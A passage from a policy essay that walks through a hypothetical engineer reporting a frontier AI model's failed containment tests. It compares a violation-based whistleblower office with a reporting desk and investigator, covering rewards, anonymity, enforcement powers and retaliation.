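Suppose Congress creates a whistleblower office and requires developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. The engineer first calls the office's advice body. A lawyer there reads the company's framework and finds a promise to isolate new models until they pass certain tests. The engineer's model has not passed, so the engineer now has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken a federal rule.

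The engineer submits the tip anonymously through a lawyer. The office's staff rank it highly because it identifies the model, the test and the promise. They demand the company's records and find the breach. If the company pays a $2 million penalty, the engineer receives between $200,000 and $600,000 at the SEC's rates. Whether the company also has to stop using the model depends on what the rule lets the government order.

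If the framework lacked one sentence, the company's promise to isolate its models, the evidence and the danger would be the same, but the advice body would have to tell the engineer that there is probably no violation. The office might pass the warning to another agency as a courtesy, but it could not impose a penalty, and there would be no reward.

The engineer would do better with a reporting desk and a separate investigator, because neither requires a violation. The engineer gives their name to the desk, and a scientist calls back the same evening to ask which systems the model can reach and how anyone knows this. The scientist then removes the name, the test date and the team size from the report. The desk also has a report from a different developer about a similar weakness in the same kind of test software, which makes both reports more credible.

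The desk sends the case to the investigator. A subpoena for the records of one test would reveal the whistleblower to the company, so the investigator asks for the records of every containment test from the past six months. The logs confirm the engineer's account. The investigator urgently recommends that the company disconnect the model, and warns other developers about the software.

A sensible company would probably follow the investigator's recommendation, but it could refuse. The investigator would then have to take the findings to someone with the power to give an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, that would be the Commerce Secretary, but only if the danger was imminent and catastrophic. Otherwise, the investigator could publish the recommendation and hope that customers and investors would react.

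The engineer could still lose their job. NASA's promise of confidentiality works in aviation partly because there are so many pilots, while this company may have shown the results to only five people. If managers correctly guessed who made the report, removing the engineer's name from it would not help. The engineer would need a law like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act that listed both the desk and the investigator as recipients and did not require proof that the company had failed to respond.
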